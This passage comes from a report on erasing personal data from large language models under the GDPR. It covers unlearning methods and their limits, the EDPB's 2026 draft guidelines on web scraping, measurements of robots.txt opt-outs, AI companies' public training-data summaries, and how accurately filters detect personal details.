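Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA with 20 shards of 50 slices each. On shopping records, it handled eight deletion requests 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and on pictures of house numbers it handled 18 requests 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced the drop in accuracy to about two points, but that model's training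 data would then be outside the shards.

More shards make retraining faster but the models less accurate. *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026) reports that, for small models that classify film reviews, going from 5 shards to 200 cut the time to retrain a shard from 0.19 seconds to 0.0035 seconds and lowered accuracy from 80.7% to 78.6%.

*DP2Unlearning* (2025) describes SISA as impractical for large language models. The developer would have to train and store a model for every shard, and run all of them for every answer. Letting the models learn from each other, as in the method of *IDSISA* (2026), can restore some of the lost accuracy. But data from one shard may then influence models trained on other shards, so the developer may have to retrain those as well.

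Another exact method keeps a single model but records how the developer trained it. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) logs the order of the examples, the random choices and the size of each adjustment. To delete data, the developer returns to a version saved before the model first saw it and repeats the rest of the training with blanks in its place. In a test that removed a random 5% of the examples from a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, every parameter matched those from a separate run without the data.

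This result proves that exact deletion is possible in a language model with billions of parameters, but the developer may have to repeat much of the training run. Deleting one passage that occurs at a random point in training means repeating, on average, half of the run. The average rises to 90% for nine scattered passages and 99% for 99. The method also requires the same software and type of hardware as the original run, and it works only on models whose training was recorded in this way.

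### Changing the model without retraining it

Most methods that researchers call unlearning adjust the parameters of the finished model. Training raises the probability the model assigns to passages in the corpus, and gradient ascent lowers it for the forget set, the passages to be unlearned. Negative preference optimisation, a related method, treats those passages as examples of bad answers. Both need far less computation than retraining.

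Used alone, gradient ascent also damages the rest of the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, cite an earlier test in which it destroyed nearly all of a model's useful ability. Developers therefore usually train the model on other text at the same time to preserve what it should still know. With this safeguard, the model in the same test lost 18% of its useful ability.

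Editing replaces what a model outputs about a particular subject, such as the birthplace it gives for someone. This is closer to correction than to erasure, and related questions may still produce the old answer. Developers can also train a model to respond "I don't know" when asked about someone, but Yoon and colleagues point out that this changes the model's behaviour without necessarily removing what it has learned.

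Filters block certain questions or answers without changing the model. They are cheap and quick to install, and they can block information the model has inferred or invented as well as what it has memorised. But the company has to specify what to block, so it may have to keep a person's name to suppress it. Filters also don't protect published weights.

### When forgotten text comes back

Two benchmarks from 2024 shaped how researchers test unlearning. TOFU contains 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. Researchers train a model on the full set, make it forget some of the entries, and compare it with a model trained without those entries. MUSE uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. It tests whether a model can still continue the forgotten text or answer questions about it, and whether an observer can tell that the text was in the training data. It also measures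 how well the model still performs otherwise.

Yoon and colleagues object that many later studies dropped the comparison with a retrained model and counted any failure to give the right answer as forgetting. A model that refuses every question about a person then gets the best possible score, even though a retrained model would sometimes give a partly correct answer based on other sources.

Zhang and colleagues found that compressing a model can bring back text that unlearning was meant to remove. Companies often compress models by rounding their parameters so that they take up less memory. Models that had undergone unlearning with safeguards for their other abilities retained on average 21% of what they were supposed to forget, but 83% after rounding to 4 bits per parameter. With one unlearning method, the figure for the Harry Potter novels rose from 13% to about 89%.

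The likely reason is that unlearning changes the parameters very little. If the parameters in one part of a model range from −1 to 1, the formula that Zhang and colleagues use for 4-bit compression rounds each to the nearest multiple of 0.125. If unlearning has moved a parameter from 0.500 to 0.510, both values round to 0.500 and the change disappears. With 8 bits the steps are about 0.008, so 0.510 becomes 0.508 and most of the change survives. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) also reports that, in tests on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, most unlearning methods did much worse after 4-bit compression, but 8-bit compression made little difference.

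Further training can also recover information that unlearning seemed to have removed. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) further trained unlearned models on some of the removed facts, then tested them on other removed facts that could not be guessed from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, so the weights must still have contained much of the information.

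Deeb and Roger also warn that tests may overstate how well unlearning works if the model learned the facts in a short extra round of training, as in TOFU. Models instead learn from crawled forum posts during their main training. If their finding holds for personal data, someone who downloaded a model and knew some of the erased details could use them to recover others.

Newer unlearning methods withstand compression better. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports MUSE scores for one of them after 4-bit compression. The scores measure how closely a model's output overlaps with the forgotten text or the correct answers, so lower is better. For the Harry Potter novels, compression did not bring anything back. For the news articles, it brought back some knowledge, raising the score for continuing the text from 1.1 to 5.8 and the score for answering questions from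 19.4 to 28.8.

*Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) describes a method that resists prompts designed to recover forgotten information. Its leakage score was 11.6%, compared with 16.5% and 19.8% for two other methods, but 4-bit compression still weakened it. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that how well a method resists relearning the removed material can differ markedly from how well it resists training on unrelated data. It also found that compression affected the removal of particular content more than the removal of hazardous knowledge, such as how to make weapons. Erasure requests are more like the removal of particular content, so results for hazardous knowledge may overstate how well unlearning would work for them.

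### Which duties each method can meet

A company has to delete someone's text from the corpus whether or not the model is personal data. Deletion also keeps the text out of later models, as long as the company does not crawl it again. Any further obligation depends on whether the model's weights are personal data, which is disputed.

| Method | If the weights contain the person's data | If they do not |
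|---|---|---|
| Deleting the text from the corpus | Does not erase the data in the model | Enough for erasure, apart from outputs |
| Full retraining, sharding or replay | Erases the data, unless other texts contain them | More than erasure requires |
| Gradient methods | May erase the data, if tests show that nobody can reasonably recover them | Can help keep the data out of answers |
| Editing | Can correct a statement, but may leave the old one recoverable | Can correct some answers |
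| Filters | Do not erase the data | Can keep the data out of answers |

The role gradient methods could play depends on what erasure means for a model. Bourtoule and colleagues want the deleted data to have no influence on the model. The EDPB's test for anonymity is less demanding, because it accepts an insignificant likelihood that someone could obtain the data. If the same test applies to erasure, a company would have to show that nobody is reasonably likely to recover the person's data, even with many attempts, but its model would not have to match one retrained without the data.

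A company that keeps its weights secret has a better chance of showing this, since it can test the exact version it runs and limit what users do. A company that publishes its weights also has to consider people who compress the model or train it further.

Regulators may accept less than the table suggests. The CNIL presents retraining and filters as two ways to respond to requests, provided the company can show that they work. The EDPB mentions filters and techniques meant to remove personal data after training as extra safeguards that can help a company justify its processing, but it does not decide whether they satisfy Article 17.

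Bogen and colleagues compare filters with the remedy in a 2019 CJEU ruling, which required Google to remove links from search results but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. The comparison works for a chatbot's output but less well for the model itself, for the same reasons that weaken the Cologne court's comparison with search engines.

Retraining does not guarantee that a chatbot will stop revealing information about someone. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a user who enters a person's address and other details, and the model correctly guesses something about the person's health from what it learned from similar people. That answer is personal data even if the company has erased everything it held about the person, so the company may need to filter the chatbot's answers as well as delete data. Removing one person's data can also make a model reveal someone else's, as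 the experiments with email addresses showed.

The effect of an objection depends on when it arrives. Before training, the company can leave the data out. The EDPB suggests a list where people can object by registering the names they use on particular websites, even before the company collects anything. After training, an objection keeps the data out of the next model. If the current model contains the person's data, running it also counts as processing that data, and the company has to stop unless it has compelling grounds. It would probably argue that it cannot withdraw a chatbot used by millions over one post.

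That argument may defeat an objection, but not an erasure request from someone who shows that the company used their data unlawfully. Article 17 then requires the company to erase the data, without weighing erasure against the company's interests, unless an exception applies. The legal ground for training therefore affects every later request.

### How companies respond

Public information about how AI companies handle individual requests is limited. Neither OpenAI, in its reply to the Garante, nor Meta, in its promise to the Cologne court, committed to retraining an existing model without a person's data.

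In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". The same happened with several other names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT falsely stated that he had gone to prison for bribery. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and ChatGPT could soon write it again.

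Blocking a name works even when the company cannot find out why the model produces a false statement. But it blocks true statements too, and it affects everyone with the same name. For example, ChatGPT could not summarise an article that mentioned a different Brian Hood. Blocking can also draw attention to the people it is meant to protect. In 2024, users compiled lists of the blocked names and speculated about the reasons.

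A more precise filter would block only the false or private statement, but it would have to recognise that statement in any wording. The EDPB suggests that people who report memorised data also explain how they got the model to produce it. The company could then repeat the prompt, try an unlearning method and check whether it worked. This would help people who have seen the model's answer themselves, but not people whose data has been extracted only by strangers.

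## The July 2026 draft rules on web scraping, and what they would remove from a corpus

Erasing someone's data from a trained model is difficult, so it matters what a company collects in the first place. On 7 July 2026 the EDPB adopted draft Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping (the automated copying of web pages) for generative AI. The draft applies to private companies that scrape other organisations' websites, hire someone to do it, or obtain a dataset that someone else scraped. It does not cover platforms that train on their own users' posts, as Meta does. Guidelines are not law, but the national authorities usually follow what they have agreed in the EDPB.

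### Choosing what to crawl

A crawl can be targeted, for example at Dutch-language pages about gardening, or untargeted, with a crawler that follows every link it finds. The EDPB warns that a company running an untargeted crawl may know little about whose data it is collecting. The EDPB does not prohibit such crawls, and it accepts that data minimisation allows training on large volumes of personal data. But before the crawler starts, the company has to work out which data its model needs.

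At this stage the EDPB wants the company to:

- consider using synthetic data instead of personal data;
- define precise criteria for what it will collect, and make an inventory of the data;
- filter out kinds of data it does not need, such as bank transactions or locations;
- skip kinds of sites that routinely contain sensitive data or data about vulnerable people, such as social networks for minors;
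- skip sites that clearly oppose scraping.

A site owner can express that opposition in robots.txt, a short text file at a fixed address, by asking crawlers to stay away from some or all pages. The request can apply to all crawlers or to named ones, such as OpenAI's GPTBot or Common Crawl's CCBot. The EDPB also mentions ai.txt, a similar file for AI. Neither file can stop a crawler that ignores it. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers put test files on their own servers and found that some categories of bots obeyed them more than others. The EDPB also counts logins and CAPTCHAs, which are tests meant to let people through and keep programs out, as opposition, and these can block crawlers.

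The draft does not settle how specific an objection has to be. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. Of the sites that opted out of AI training by naming crawlers, 20% to 42%, depending on the country, named only one operator's crawlers. If a gardening forum names only OpenAI's GPTBot, its owner may object to OpenAI in particular, or may not have heard of other AI crawlers. A cautious developer would skip the forum either way, but a competitor of OpenAI could argue that the owner had not clearly objected to the competitor's crawler.

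### Cleaning what the crawler brings back

The EDPB recommends using filters during and after the crawl to detect personal data by their format, such as telephone and social security numbers. Where feasible, the company should also replace some or all of the real data with synthetic data, and anonymise or at least pseudonymise the rest, for instance by swapping names for placeholders.

These steps would do little to anonymise tuinfluiter58's post about the secateurs. A filter would catch a telephone number under the post, and a placeholder could replace the username, but the filter would miss "my Parkinson's diagnosis" because the phrase has no distinctive format. With its wording intact, the post would remain personal data, so the company would still need a legal ground for using it.

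To keep the data accurate, the EDPB recommends that companies use official and well-maintained sources, record when they scraped each page, and check random samples before training. The date helps because a statement about someone's job or marriage may no longer be true three years later.

### Who answers for a ready-made dataset

A contractor that scrapes on a developer's documented instructions may be a processor, which leaves the developer responsible as controller. If two companies decide together what to scrape and why, they share the responsibility. If a developer obtains a dataset that another company scraped for its own purposes, the other company is responsible for the scraping and the developer for the training, for which it needs its own legal ground. Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026), a law firm's summary, therefore suggests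 that buyers investigate how the seller obtained the data.

The age of such datasets is a particular problem. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec et al., 2025) points out that Common Crawl obeys the robots.txt file it finds on the day it visits a site. A developer may download the archive years later, after the site's owner has blocked AI crawlers. The EDPB does not specify which version of the file counts. Since the developer is the controller for its own use, it is safer to check the current version.

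The draft does not cover companies that scrape and sell data but do not train models, although the GDPR still applies to them. EPIC criticised this gap in its comments to the EDPB on 30 October. Data brokers often scrape huge datasets for several kinds of customers, and the draft's advice on criteria and risk assessments before a crawl does not apply to them. The gap is serious because by the time a developer buys the data, it is too late to decide not to scrape a site.

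### When a public notice is enough

A scraper that collects personal data must normally inform each person under Article 14 of the GDPR, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB warns companies not to rely on this exception routinely if they are not working on archives, research or statistics. Companies must weigh the effort of notifying people against how not knowing would affect them, for the dataset as a whole, taking into account the number of people, the age of the data and the company's safeguards.

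In one of the EDPB's examples, a developer collects 20 years of posts from social media pages and discussion forums, leaving out pages on which people are directly identifiable. The posts contain no direct identifiers but may concern millions of people, and the developer has no means of contacting them all, so it may publish a notice instead. In another example, a company fine-tunes a model on two years of discussions in a closed group of 5,000 people. It has their full names and email addresses, so it must write to each of them.

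Most web corpora fall between these examples. They contain both recent and old posts, and many pages give the author's name but no contact address. Few general crawls could also take the step assumed in the favourable example without losing much of their text, because news reports, biographies and staff pages identify people directly.

A company that relies on the exception must always publish the information. The notice must describe the kinds of data, the purpose, the legal ground and the crawler, and list the sources as completely as possible. If the list is incomplete, the company must explain which kinds of sources are missing and why. The EDPB considers it good practice to add the scraped web addresses in searchable form, with the dates of collection.

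Privacy World's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026), a commentary from the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, objects that nobody reads a notice addressed to everyone on a company's website. That is probably true of a general privacy policy. A searchable list would be more useful, because tuinfluiter58 could look up the forum, see that the company had copied it and send a request identifying the post. The EDPB recommends such a list but doesn't require it.

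### What people can expect when they post

The EDPB dismisses consent as a legal ground for nearly all scraping, which leaves legitimate interest. Most of what the draft adds to the 2024 opinion concerns the balancing test, particularly what people can reasonably expect.

The EDPB accepts that many people now know that others may collect and reuse what they publish online, but it does not accept that people always expect this, for every purpose and by every company. Generally, people are more likely to expect reuse of something they themselves made public. Users can expect AI developers to scrape their content if a platform is freely accessible, does not ban scraping and tells them that others may scrape it, but not if a platform uses robots.txt and CAPTCHAs and states that it does not allow AI training on their data.

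Many forums have no restrictions in robots.txt and have never mentioned AI to their members. The EDPB states that the absence of a robots.txt file is not consent, but its examples do not show what members of such a forum should expect. A restriction also weighs less in this test if people do not know about it, and few forum members look at robots.txt. The file matters to them mainly because it gives scrapers a reason to skip the entire site.

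The draft also lists data that a company can leave out to tip the balance in its favour. The list includes pages behind a login and details, such as exact posting times, that a site's technical interface gives to a scraper but not to an ordinary visitor. The EDPB also mentions publications that could expose someone to abuse or violence, and online directories in which anyone can look up a person's address. It includes the directories because people may not realise how accessible their entries are.

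The EDPB concludes that the balancing test is generally met for one kind of text model. This applies when the developer uses only freely accessible sources in which the people concerned manifestly made the content public, leaves out works whose owners have objected to text and data mining under copyright law, limits memorisation, lets people exercise their rights and publishes its sources. A corpus with ordinary social media posts would not qualify, because such posts can include information that the person concerned did not make public, as when Mia Müller's cousin posted about her operation.

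Privacy World also doubts that data protection authorities can judge the copyright part of this example. Civil courts normally decide whether a scraper has infringed a site owner's rights, and under the AI Act, the EU's AI Office supervises how developers of general-purpose models treat copyright opt-outs. A data protection authority could still notice that a developer had ignored a clear robots.txt file, but it would struggle to decide whether a disputed licence was valid.

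### Sensitive data collected by accident

Even a careful crawl will pick up special category data, and Jameson notes in *Mind the gap* that none of the exceptions in Article 9 applies neatly to developing a model. The EDPB, like the Cologne court in the Meta case, looks for a solution in *GC and Others* (C-136/17), the CJEU's 2019 judgment on search engines.

In that case the CJEU limited the ban to what lies within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". An operator becomes responsible by listing a page in the results for someone's name, and it has to check the page when that person asks.

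The EDPB would let an AI developer use this reasoning only if:

- its processing has relevant similarities to that of a search engine;
- it collects sensitive data only incidentally, despite its efforts to avoid them;
- it is difficult or impossible to tell whether the dataset contains such data, and so to avoid collecting them;
- it takes the measures within its power to keep the data from spreading.

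The last condition makes the draft much stricter than the Cologne judgment, which required Meta to act only when someone asked. The EDPB expects precautions at every stage. The developer has to filter out sensitive data during the crawl and delete any it finds afterwards. If someone asks for deletion, a plausible indication that the data are sensitive is enough. The developer also has to test whether anyone can extract such data from the model, filter the model's answers and keep monitoring them. In the longer term, the EDPB wants developers to consider machine unlearning.

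Privacy World objects that a developer cannot delist one person from a trained model, a point that also weakens the Cologne court's reasoning. The EDPB concedes that personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model".

The comparison with search engines works better for the corpus, because a developer can delete a post from it much as a search engine drops a link. For the model, the comparison fails only if the weights can contain personal data, which the EDPB believes but the Hamburg Commissioner denies. The rule the EDPB borrows is therefore hardest to justify on the EDPB's own view of models. The EDPB is also vague about what training has in common with search, except that both involve copying vast numbers of pages that nobody has read first.

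The Digital Omnibus would replace this analogy with an explicit exception for leftover sensitive data. Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* suggests that the measures in the draft could show what safeguards the exception would require.

### How much of the web has opted out

The robots.txt exclusion is the easiest in the draft to measure. Longpre and colleagues (2024) audited 14,000 web domains behind three widely used corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. According to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a consent and payment protocol, they found that robots.txt closed almost none of the text to AI crawlers in April 2023, but more than 5% of the tokens a year later. For the best-maintained domains, the share by then was over a quarter.

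Terms of service restricted far more text, about 45% of C4, and often contradicted the same site's robots.txt. The EDPB tells developers to skip sites that object "through the use of technical measures". If a sentence in a site's terms also counted as clear opposition, developers would lose several times as much text.

Fan and colleagues repeated the exercise with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages from Common Crawl. When they removed every page whose site blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, the corpus lost 8% of its tokens. That figure understates how much of the web blocks AI crawlers, since sites that blocked Common Crawl from the start were never in the corpus. Lawenda measured this effect in Slovakia with a random sample from the national register of domains. Of the sites missing from Common Crawl's recent lists, 4.78% opted out of AI training, compared with 2.94% of those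 on the lists.

In Lawenda's full crawl, the share of sites that opted out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. These figures look low next to the 8% because they give a small business's site the same weight as a national newspaper's. Popular sites opted out between 3.6 and 13 times as often as others. Of the 131 German sites in the world's top 10,000, 31.3% opted out.

Lawenda also found that 78% of opt-outs in the Czech Republic came from the default settings of web hosting companies, nearly all of them from Shoptet, a platform for web shops. Shoptet's opt-out line appeared on 23 of 25 sampled shops between August and September 2026. Without it, the Czech rate would have been 0.84%. Default opt-outs reached between 60% and 95% of a provider's sites, while those that owners have to switch on reached at most 2.1%.

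A single company can therefore close thousands of sites to AI developers within weeks. This change probably protects few people, since a shop's pages are mostly about its products. A small forum whose owner has never thought about robots.txt stays open unless its hosting company closes it.

None of these figures accounts for the draft's other exclusions. A developer that also skipped sites for minors, sites about sensitive subjects and pages that name people would lose more text, though these studies do not show how much.

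### Models trained without the opted-out sites

Fan and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each to find out what a developer loses by respecting robots.txt. They trained one on all of FineWeb-Edu and another on the version without opted-out sites. For a third, they also removed 1,158 news publishers, about 4% of the remaining tokens, to simulate the whole news industry opting out.

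| Training data | Average score on ten general tests | Score on questions about New York Times articles |
|---|---|---|
| All sites | 42.5 | 28.9 |
| Without opted-out sites | 42.8 | 27.5 |
| Also without 1,158 news publishers | 42.6 | 27.3 |

The general scores hardly differ, but the model trained without opted-out sites did worse at facts from tables and lists, and at recognising statements altered to mislead it. Fan and colleagues also took a model trained on about 1.6 trillion tokens without opted-out sites and continued its training with the medical sites restored. It scored 63.0 on questions about biomedical research, against 61.4 for a model that continued without them. The same comparison after much shorter training showed no gain, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

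In the experiment, removing the opted-out sites shortened the longest passage the model copied from a New York Times article by about 8% on average. The reduction is small partly because other sites republish the newspaper's articles, so the share of documents containing a long passage from a Times article fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%. This matters for privacy because even if a newspaper blocks crawlers, a person whose divorce it reported will still be in the corpus if a smaller site has copied the story.

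Removing the opted-out sites also lowered the shares of news and of science and technology in the corpus and raised the share of personal blogs. Honoring robots.txt therefore mainly removes publishers' work and leaves in much of what people write about themselves and their families. This makes sense for protecting copyright but is poorly targeted for protecting privacy.

It also conflicts with the EDPB's advice to use reliable sources. Lawenda cites a 2026 study by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, in which 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. A developer that skips every site that objects may keep a rumour about a politician and lose the article that corrected it. Fan and colleagues found no drop in their model's knowledge of political facts when they removed the news publishers, which suggests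 that other sites repeat much of the reporting. They did not test what the model had learned about individuals.

Developers can also respect opt-outs in a real product. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open multilingual model whose developers applied current AI-crawler blocks to two large corpora, FineWeb and FineWeb-2. They lost more tokens in English than in other languages, and found that sites blocked GPTBot more often than any other crawler. Fan and colleagues leave open whether their results hold for larger models, or if many more sites opt out. Lawenda's figures for 2026 suggest that the recent growth in opt-outs need not harm a general model much, at least in the Czech Republic and Slovakia, where most of the new opt-outs came from web shops.

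### Objections to the draft

Zyte, a company that sells scraping services, argues that robots.txt is a poor expression of a person's wishes. In Zyte's *Why Europe’s new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark*, its legal chief Sally-Anne Hinfey points out that website owners use the file to manage automated traffic, and that it cannot distinguish personal data from other content. Someone may post on a social network because they want the whole world to read it, and the platform, which controls the file, may then adopt a policy against AI.

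Lawenda's results support and extend this criticism, since on many sites not even the owner chose the setting, let alone the people who post there. But the EDPB uses the file as a reason to leave a site alone, not as evidence of a person's decision. Mistakes in that direction are less harmful to people, because a company that wrongly skips a forum loses some text, while the members of a wrongly scraped forum may be unable to get their data out of the model. Zyte also describes the absence of a block as tending to make scraping lawful, but in the EDPB's example the platform had told its users about scraping as well.

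Zyte's warning about "accidental monopolies" is harder to answer. According to Pinsent Masons' *EU guidance helps clarify AI web scraping requirements*, the lawyer Wouter Seinen thinks the draft gives platforms more certainty. The draft does not cover platforms that train on their own users' posts, so a large platform could use that certainty to shut out other developers and still train on the posts itself. Meta, for example, took measures against scraping for years before it trained on its users' posts, and the draft would protect those users only from Meta's competitors.

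EPIC, by contrast, wants the EDPB to state more firmly that scraping for AI training is nearly always unlawful. That rule would be clear, but the EDPB could hardly adopt it without abandoning its 2024 opinion, which accepted that developing a chatbot can be a legitimate interest. EPIC also criticizes the draft for ignoring data brokers, which the EDPB could address without abandoning that opinion.

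Privacy World objects more broadly that the duties conflict with the EDPB's own concessions. The EDPB admits that a company may not know what an untargeted crawl has collected, but still expects it to set precise criteria and filters in advance. It also admits that data are hard to remove from a model, but counts output filters in the company's favour, although they only hide the data. Privacy World concludes that, in practice, a company complies by keeping a good record of its efforts, whether or not they reduce the intrusion.

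The complaint about knowledge is only partly convincing. A developer can exclude a social network for teenagers or a patients' forum without reading every page, though an untargeted crawler will keep finding sites that no one has listed. The objection to filters applies fully to published weights, which filters do not protect. But if a company keeps the weights private, a good filter reduces harm by making it less likely that anyone will see a person's diagnosis.

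The consultation closed on 30 October 2026, and in mid-November the EDPB's consultation page still listed only the July version. The rules on robots.txt seem likely to survive, since the EDPB kept them in a four-page summary for developers that it published in October (Rijo, 2026, *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*). IAPP's *Thought for the week* predicts no major change to the structure of the draft. The final text may not be ready until the summer of 2027 if it takes as long as the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), on the EU's rules for online platforms, which took just over a year from draft to final version.

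## What companies collect, filter and exclude, and how it changes their models

The EDPB wants developers to publish the sources of their scraped text. Similarly, Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act already requires companies that offer a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a summary of the content they used to train it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the summary's format. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the summaries should help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, to exercise their rights.

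Companies were slow to comply. Open Future's opinion piece *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (December 2025) found no meaningful summaries for the newest models from OpenAI, Google and the French company Mistral. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, grades the summaries for transparency and usefulness. In early December 2026, its *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, and 46 models that seemed to need one but had none.

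The template has questions about how a company respects copyright and removes illegal content, but none about removing personal information. A company that doesn't mention doing this may still do it.

### Web pages, purchased data and public posts

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Common Crawl, pages collected by the company's crawler GPTBot, material from partners, private datasets, users' conversations and synthetic data. The text alone comes to more than 10 trillion tokens. OpenAI says its crawled data goes back to about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed, but does not explain how it obtained the earliest pages.

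Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, lists much the same sources and adds "acquired physical texts". Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family and names no datasets, public or private. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for its model Muse Spark, lists public posts from Facebook and Instagram. None of the four companies names a private dataset it obtained.

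| Company and model | Web data | Users' chats | Removal of personal information, according to the company | AIAL's grades for transparency and usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Common Crawl, GPTBot | Individuals' ChatGPT and Codex sessions, unless they opt out | "Advanced data filtering processes", no figures | C+ and D+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Common Crawl, ClaudeBot | Consumers' chats if their setting allows it, and feedback | Not mentioned in the summary | C and D+ |
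| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | Google's crawlers, unnamed public datasets | Gemini Apps chats, depending on settings | Not mentioned in the summary | C+ and C |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Meta's crawlers, public datasets, public posts | Conversations with Meta's AI | De-identifies "certain data", no figures | C and D+ |

Mistral publishes a separate summary for each model, and AIAL gave Mistral Large 3 a C on both counts. But AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) notes that Mistral does not identify its crawler. The owner of a gardening forum who wants to keep Mistral out therefore cannot block its crawler by name in robots.txt, and would have to block every crawler, including search engines' crawlers.

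The template also asks for the most relevant domains a company crawled. In August 2026 AIAL found that no company had named specific websites, and that most companies using Common Crawl had not said which version. OpenAI, for instance, lists "community and general-interest sites". The gardener tuinfluiter58 cannot tell from this whether OpenAI copied the forum, so has no good way to decide where to send an erasure request. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) page adds that Anthropic gives little detail on how it keeps up with requests from people exercising their rights.

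Outsiders can check some of what the companies say. A website's owner can see in the server logs whether GPTBot or ClaudeBot obeyed robots.txt. But an opt-out may not cover all of a company's training. Google lets publishers opt their pages out of use for Gemini through a control called Google-Extended. According to The Decoder, a vice president at Google DeepMind confirmed in court that Google's search division could still train on those pages for use in search.

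It is much harder to check what companies do with data after collecting it. In 2023 Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, said the company had tried to exclude datasets made up mostly of personal information, such as LinkedIn's. Tech Newsday's *Meta admits to using public Facebook posts to train AI models* (2023) reports that he said in the same interview that most of the training data for Meta's new assistants came from publicly available posts, including those on Facebook and Instagram. Meta now states on its transparency page that its datasets may include names and other details that people share publicly or tell its AI. It also mentions "de-identifying" some data, but doesn't say which data, how it does this or how well it works.

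None of the four summaries names a country or region whose data the company left out. The regional differences are mostly in what users can refuse. GZERO Media's *Your Facebook and Instagram posts are now AI-training data* reports that Meta trained on public posts going back to 2007 and let Europeans opt out. When Meta extended the training to European posts in 2025, it excluded private WhatsApp conversations, according to Fortune (2025).

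### Whose chats become training data

Until 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only if they had opted in. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), published on 28 August, changed this policy for its Free, Pro and Max plans, including coding sessions. Existing users had until 8 October to decide whether Anthropic could train on their new and resumed chats. After that date, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. The change did not apply to business, government and education customers or to companies that build on Claude through its programming interface.

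Anthropic keeps new and resumed chats for five years if the user allows training, and for 30 days otherwise. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training but does not change a model already trained on it.

Anthropic describes this as a choice, and its current notice on model training refers to users who have "opted into" it. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, calls it a move from opt-in to opt-out, and Goldfarb's *Updates to Anthropic's Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), written by a law firm, says that training applies by default. These outside descriptions are more accurate, because users who accepted the pop-up without changing the setting agreed to training. Under Recital 32 of the GDPR, a pre-ticked box is not consent, so such a default would not be enough if Anthropic needed consent. If the company relies on legitimate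 interest, the pop-up counts as a safeguard, and is more visible than a switch deep in the settings.

Business customers usually get better terms, but a company may still keep data that it excludes from training. According to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5, but keeps prompts 30 days*, Anthropic retains some organisations' prompts to its most capable models for 30 days.

A user's setting also determines what happens to other people's information. Google (2026) warns that Gemini may start listening by mistake, for example when a noise resembles "Hey Google". If Gemini responds, Google treats the recording like any other input and may use it to improve its models if the user's settings allow this. The recording may include other people in the room, who have no setting to change. By late October Google also listed screen content and the names of smart home devices among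 the data it collects from Gemini users, though this does not mean it trains on them.

Anthropic says it uses automated tools to "filter or obfuscate sensitive data" in the chats it keeps. Like OpenAI and Meta, it gives no error rate.

### How well filters find personal details

The simplest filter is pattern matching. A program looks for text in a fixed format, such as an email address or a 16-digit card number, and deletes it or replaces it with a placeholder. This is fast enough for trillions of tokens, but it misses personal data without a fixed format and flags harmless text that happens to match. Presidio, a widely used Microsoft tool, combines patterns with a program that recognises names. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) ran it on captions and text in images from the web for *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*. It flagged random strings of digits as identity numbers and bank accounts,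 so they had to check its results by hand.

A trained detector also uses the surrounding words to identify personal details. In April 2026 OpenAI released one called Privacy Filter, which is small enough to run on a laptop. It marks eight kinds of detail: names, addresses, email addresses, telephone numbers, dates, web addresses, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. OpenAI (2026) reports that, on a large set of artificial documents, the filter found 98% of the personal details (recall), and 94% of what it marked was personal detail (precision), both counted in tokens.

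Those are good figures, but if a very large web corpus contained a billion tokens of personal details, a filter with 98% recall would still leave 20 million of them in place. OpenAI also tested the filter on short English examples in which a clue, such as "my home number is", came before the detail, came after it or was missing. Recall fell when the text gave fewer clues.

| Kind of detail | Found with a clue before it | Found with a clue after it | Found without a clue |
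|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 100% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Name | 99.4% | 95.5% | 88.5% |
| Telephone number | 91.9% | 57.4% | 31.8% |
| Address | 41.4% | 36.8% | 21.4% |
| All eight kinds | 86.3% | 70.5% | 58.4% |

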